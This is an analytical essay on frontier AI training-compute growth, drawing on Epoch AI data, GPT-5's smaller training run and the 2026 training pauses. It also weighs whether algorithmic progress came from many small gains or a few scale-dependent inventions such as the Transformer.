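Six records in five years is about 1.2 a year. If they arrived at random, growth in a given year would fluctuate by at least 90% of its average. The published trend looks smoother partly because Epoch AI fits it to the five or ten largest models at each date rather than to the record alone.

One can test how much depends on the leader by removing xAI's models from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. The rates below are simple arithmetic from the first and last record, not fitted trends:

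| Largest model at the end | Growth per year since GPT-3 | Growth per year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (all companies) | 4.7-fold | 4.9-fold |
| Claude Opus 4 (without xAI) | 3.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| GPT-4.5 (without xAI or Opus 4) | 3.1-fold | 1.8-fold |

The last row is there because Epoch AI calls its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative. Either way, fivefold growth between early 2023 and early 2025 seems to have depended on one company, xAI, which was founded only in 2023. The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 may be too low, though. It is an eighth of the estimate for Grok 4, yet Epoch AI later guessed that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train. Also, if xAI had never existed, its rivals might have bought some of the chips it bought.

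The trend used to depend less on one company. Up to May 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each increased the training compute of their largest models about fivefold a year, and Meta about sevenfold, though these estimates have wide uncertainty intervals. Without any one of these companies, the frontier would probably have been lower for a while but grown at about the same rate.

### The same suppliers

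The five developers are not independent either. Nearly four fifths of Google's capacity consists of chips it designed itself, but the other large cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia. TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in 2025 the bottlenecks in making AI chips were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory. A shortage of either holds back every developer at once.

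Suppliers also depend on a few customers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, four or five customers provide about half of Nvidia's data centre revenue. If two of them cut their orders together, suppliers would have to reconsider how much new capacity to build.

Electricity is another shared constraint. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build.

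Shared shocks can also speed up growth. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Chip supply has therefore grown less steadily than training compute.

### Competition and building plans

With so few companies making the decisions and buying from the same suppliers, training compute should grow unevenly. Competition is one reason it has grown more smoothly than that. A company that falls far behind in compute risks losing customers to a competitor with a better model, much as chipmakers lost sales when they missed a generation of chips, so it has a strong reason to catch up.

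Long building times also make spending predictable. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the large cloud companies would invest $155.1 billion in the first quarter. They invested $156.1 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This shows that companies spend close to what they plan over a few months, when most of the contracts already exist, but it is little evidence of whether they will keep making such plans.

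Planned growth in the largest AI data centres is uneven. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But Epoch AI posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* predict that no site will be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which new sites should bring the record back to its trend. At that doubling rate, catching up after a year without growth requires a 3.3-fold jump. AI companies have no shared schedule for their data centres like the chip industry's roadmaps, which set common dates for many suppliers.

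### Why GPT-5 was smaller

OpenAI's models show how one decision can depart from the trend. OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the one before. But it probably used less for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in what was worth using compute for.

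Developers first pre-train a language model on enormous amounts of data and then post-train it to do particular tasks well. Most used to spend 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, new post-training methods for reasoning let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while the cost of post-training stays at $2 million.

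OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more specialised training data, and the company was under competitive pressure to release something soon. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also cites a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the next step in OpenAI's old pattern, would have used around half of the company's chips for three months.

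Meanwhile, OpenAI's total capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, and its projected spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion. The compute in its final training run fell because the company used its growing capacity differently. Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which amounts to growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. The largest runs stayed on trend for most of that time, but they did not always produce the best models.

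The fall may also look different depending on what counts as a model's training compute. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI notes that it is unclear whether the large model's compute should then count towards the smaller one's.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI interrupted training for safety reasons in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

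Short pauses hardly matter for a trend this steep. A two-week delay that is never made up leaves compute about 6% below its old path, and a three-month delay leaves it 33% below. Both gaps are smaller than the typical error in an estimate based on test scores. A pause at OpenAI would set the frontier back only if OpenAI was about to set the record and no rival set it instead. A pause by all the leading developers would be a shared shock, with no other company to take the lead.

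### Did the trend hold in 2026?

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the largest training runs have kept growing at the earlier rate. In May 2026, Epoch AI acknowledged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that it had limited data on closed models released after early 2025. In September 2026, it still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Fivefold annual growth from July 2025 would have raised the record to about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either some company trained a much larger model without disclosing its size, or growth fell well below that rate.

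Growth in computing capacity makes larger training runs plausible. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But GPT-5 showed that a company with more capacity does not necessarily use it for a larger run. The dashboard's fivefold growth rate, which Epoch AI still gave in November 2026, is an average since 2020, so it doesn't show how fast training compute grew in the latest year.

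You's forecast from 2025 suggests a delay. He did not expect a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Transformer mentions a claim that xAI had already completed a run of that size, but calls it dubious because other estimates are closer to 10²⁶. At fivefold growth, a run twice the size of Grok 4 should have followed within about five months, by the end of 2025. (Post-training could push a model's total compute past 10²⁷ sooner.)

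### Forecasts of a slowdown

Training time is likely to stop growing first. Epoch AI estimates that it has increased 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods. If training time stopped growing, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but they would have to build data centers faster or spread each run over several sites.

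The supply of chips may limit growth next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their capacity can't grow much faster than the world's. For it to keep quadrupling, investment would have to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

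Those who expect growth to continue argue that the pause in very large runs was temporary, because companies were waiting for data centres and could improve models through reasoning methods that took little compute. They expect those methods to need more compute as post-training grows. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5 for this reason. It also doubted that post-training could keep up its pace for much more than a year. The argument for a recovery is reasonable, but investment would still reach a limit later.

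Epoch AI's projections to 2030 depend heavily on that limit. In the median scenario, training compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, ending with a single $200 billion computing cluster. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and investment levels off at $30 billion. After 2030, investment grows only 20% a year even in the median scenario. If chips still got 49% better per dollar each year and training runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year, with technical improvements contributing more than spending.

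## Is progress in AI algorithms many small gains or a few large ones?

AI models also improve because researchers get more out of the same training compute by designing better networks, changing how they train them, or choosing better text to train them on. Researchers usually measure such an advance by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. If the old method needed 4 × 10²² FLOP and the new one needs 10²², the gain is 4. The logarithm of the gain corresponds to a fall in log cost, with compute in place of money.

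### A smooth rate by assumption

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast these gains accumulate. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. They started from a known relationship:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that better algorithms make a model perform as if N and D were larger, by factors that grow exponentially with the date. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so adding the two growth rates gives a single rate of algorithmic progress. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.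 Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, although no comparison within their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

The formula assumes a constant rate, so it would give a smooth trend even if progress came in jumps. Suppose one invention cut the compute requirement a hundredfold in the middle of a ten-year period, and nothing else changed. A straight line fitted to the natural logarithm of the requirement, using evenly spaced data from those years, would fall by 0.69 a year, so the requirement would seem to halve every year.

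Ho and colleagues also let the rate of progress change once. The rate changed a lot when they split the data at the start of 2017, but little when they split it at other years. They warn that the test has little statistical power and that their method can't measure individual innovations reliably. When they gave the Transformer, a network design published in 2017, its own constant factor, they estimated a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. The 7.2-fold gain equals about two years of progress at the fitted rate.

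### Three-fold or sixty-fold a year?

Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from many tests into one measure of capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and drew a line through those that reached a given capability with the least compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares the results:

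| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, updated data | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, alternative regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 around an overall guess of 20 |

The first estimate covers only pre-training, while the others include some of the gains from post-training. Training a small model on a large one's output looks efficient if one ignores the large model's compute.

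The data are also sparse. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Continuing at that rate for a year would improve efficiency 244 million-fold (5¹²). The statistical models avoid such absurd results by adding assumptions. The 2024 estimate, for instance, treats all developers as equally good at any given date, which Parker Whitfill argues could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

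Anson Ho, who worked on two of these estimates, guesses in the Epoch AI essay that the true rate is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. But he finds it hard to see where such gains come from. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs aren't that different.

### Adding up the improvements

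Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by experiment. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
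| AdamW instead of simple gradient descent, to adjust the parameters | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | Less than 1.05-fold |

These are many small gains, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, but multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7. On a log scale, the actual gain is a third smaller than predicted. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that each part works best with the other modern parts, so removing it alone from a modern Transformer does more damage than its absence did in the original design. The random-arrival model treated improvements as independent percentage cuts, but these improvements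 clearly depend on one another.

Some advances are hard to test in small models, so the researchers took estimates from other studies: at most twofold for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each word, at most threefold for better data, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Combined with the advances they tested, these give a gain of about 76-fold, which is 1/290 of 22,000-fold.

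### One invention whose benefit grows

The gain from the Transformer depends on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, they found that the remaining loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. The exponent was 0.089 for a Transformer with the older components, so the small changes to them barely affected it.

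To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Dividing by C gives the gain:

gain ∝ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain from the algorithm about 2.4 times as large. If compute grows exponentially, so does the gain, so one invention can produce a smooth trend without any further inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the mistake of seeing one algorithm's growing benefit and inferring a steady supply of new algorithms.

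A second change, in how developers divide compute between model size and training text, also mattered more at large scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed that developers should increase model size and training text in the same proportion. The two rules give similar results for small budgets but increasingly different ones as budgets grow.

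Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total in logs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total gain. The effective number of contributing changes is about 1.8, far too few for averaging to produce a smooth trend.

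The growing benefit explains the progress after 2017 better than the jump in 2017 itself. At 2017 compute levels, the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, which in log terms is more than half of the whole gain up to 2023. A developer who switched would have jumped more than four years ahead of the 8.4-month halving trend. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the jump would have been much smaller, about eightfold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress was more punctuated than smooth exponentials suggest.

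### Sixty-three per cent a year, or zero

If the benefit of an invention grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but it is always twice that of ordinary Transformers, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

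A rapid trend measured against an old baseline therefore doesn't show that researchers are still finding better algorithms. It is also a poor guide to the gains for developers with small budgets. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies for ten years.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the performance level chosen as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) examines an earlier estimate for image recognition and finds that the rate could vary about tenfold between easy and difficult targets. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, but might need an enormous amount to reach a difficult one.

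### How much depends on the extrapolation

The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. The 2023 total therefore depends on the measured slopes continuing over roughly five more powers of ten. Small errors in the slopes have a large effect over that range. The rounded exponents above imply that the Transformer's advantage grows by about 73% a year, and raising the LSTM exponent by 0.002 would lower this to the reported 63%.

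Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. With the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI cites, gave more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The two large changes made up most of the progress in every version of the sensitivity test, so their majority share is better established than the size of the total.

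Better settings might also have improved the LSTMs, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but published very little about scaling LSTMs. The study ends in 2023, leaves out post-training, and includes no experiments on data.

Evidence from newer models only partly fits this pattern. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which covers models from 2022 to 2025, also finds that training compute drives most progress at the frontier. But it finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, where growing returns to scale would make them smallest. Its data begin after the Transformer had become standard, so it may be measuring a different kind of progress.

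### Better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Han tested the effect of training data, which Gundlach and colleagues had left out. They combined publicly known methods for building a model with public collections of training text, choosing each method and collection to represent a year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and gave the models ten fairly easy tests.

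Better data produced a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data contributed two thirds of the two gains. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, although multiplying the two separate gains gives 44-fold. As in the experiments with model components, the advances saved less compute together than their separate effects suggest.

This result is consistent with the importance of the Transformer. The oldest method Patel and Han tested, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, and they chose the best balance of model size and data for every compute budget. Their comparison therefore excludes both of the large changes in the other study and covers only a period of refinement, in which data mattered more than design.

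They warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Many advances in design keep training stable or make it practical with far more computing power, so they don't help a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP. Careful selection of data may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any data. Most of the newer datasets are selected from the same archive of web pages, so gains from better selection could run out.

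The yearly collections of training data did not improve steadily, even though data selection seems more likely than network design to produce many small gains, since developers can try one filter after another. Models trained on The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions and patents, did worse on these tests than models trained on the 2019 collection.

Small gains can also reach larger models all at once. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines contests to train a language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. In the contest for medium-sized models, most of the progress came in essentially one step, from innovations developed for small models.

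### Steps in classical algorithms

Older kinds of algorithm show the same dependence on scale more clearly. Suppose one method takes n² operations to process n items and a new one takes n·log₂n. The new method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and 50,000 times as fast for a million. If users' problems grow steadily, the benefit from a single discovery keeps growing for decades.

Sherry and Thompson (2021) examined over 100 families of algorithms. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, many families stagnated while others improved enormously. For problems with a million items, 30 to 43% of the families improved faster than hardware, and algorithmic improvements mattered more for larger problems. Average progress across the families could look steady even if each one improved in a few steps, but a user who needs one particular algorithm would still see its progress arrive in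 steps.

Progress can also be uneven within one field. The 1995 version of a leading program for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints, was more than 1,000 times as fast as the 1988 version. A comparison of programs from about 2001 and 2020 found only a ninefold gain from better algorithms. The test problems differed, but these figures imply that progress on a log scale was about eight times as fast in the first period.

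### Many small advances or a few decisive ones?

People have long disagreed about whether AI advances through many discoveries or a few. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson expected progress to come from many modest contributions spread over many organisations, as in most industries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought a few deep insights could matter far more and might put one small group far ahead. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, debated Yudkowsky on the question in 2021. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, because when many people compete to build something valuable, someone usually builds a slightly worse version first. Yudkowsky replied that one can't tell from a smooth performance curve when important new abilities will appear.

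*Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress* tries to explain why progress in many areas of machine learning looks consistent, even though the field seems to have had few important advances, each of which should have caused a spike. It suggests that AI systems may have many parts that improve separately, or that there are many minor discoveries. A reply to the post adds that researchers may find the largest improvements early, both because they look for them and because there are more ways to stumble on them.

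A few inventions can also produce a fairly smooth curve if their gains grow with scale. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence for Hanson and Christiano's view of where progress comes from. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress was concentrated in a few inventions, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. But their finding gives less support to his idea that a small group could pull far ahead, because the largest gains go to whoever can afford the most compute. Researchers may not recognise such an invention until they have run expensive tests.

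### Did one invention speed up progress in 2024?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, provides a recent test. It estimates a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark from the formula

score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where k is specific to the benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula contains neither time nor compute, so it doesn't force progress to be smooth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it, tentatively, to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

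Reasoning models were a single large advance that cut the pre-training compute needed by roughly a factor of ten, which made a smaller GPT-5 possible. But part of the gain comes from using more computation for every answer. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as much text.

The timing doesn't quite fit. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* discusses a similar acceleration in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. It dates the change to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without such reasoning are on the faster trend. Epoch AI's scores for its own index show the same problem:

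| Type of model | From | To | Rise in index | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 11.1 | 11 |
| Reasoning | o1-mini, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 6.0 | 23 |
| Reasoning | o1, December 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 7.3 | 11 |
| Reasoning | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 12.5 | 15 |

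Models without reasoning also began to improve much faster in early 2024, and more than half of their 11-point rise had come by September. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the apparent lack of progress in the first year may be partly measurement error. Still, reasoning probably didn't start the acceleration by itself.

An invention with a fixed benefit would raise the index once, after which progress would return to its old rate. Reasoning models have instead kept the index rising quickly, by about 14 points a year. Either developers have kept finding new improvements, or the benefit has grown as they put more compute into the reinforcement learning used to train these models. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of compute and can no longer grow so much faster than total compute. As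 of June 2026, the index showed no sign of slowing.
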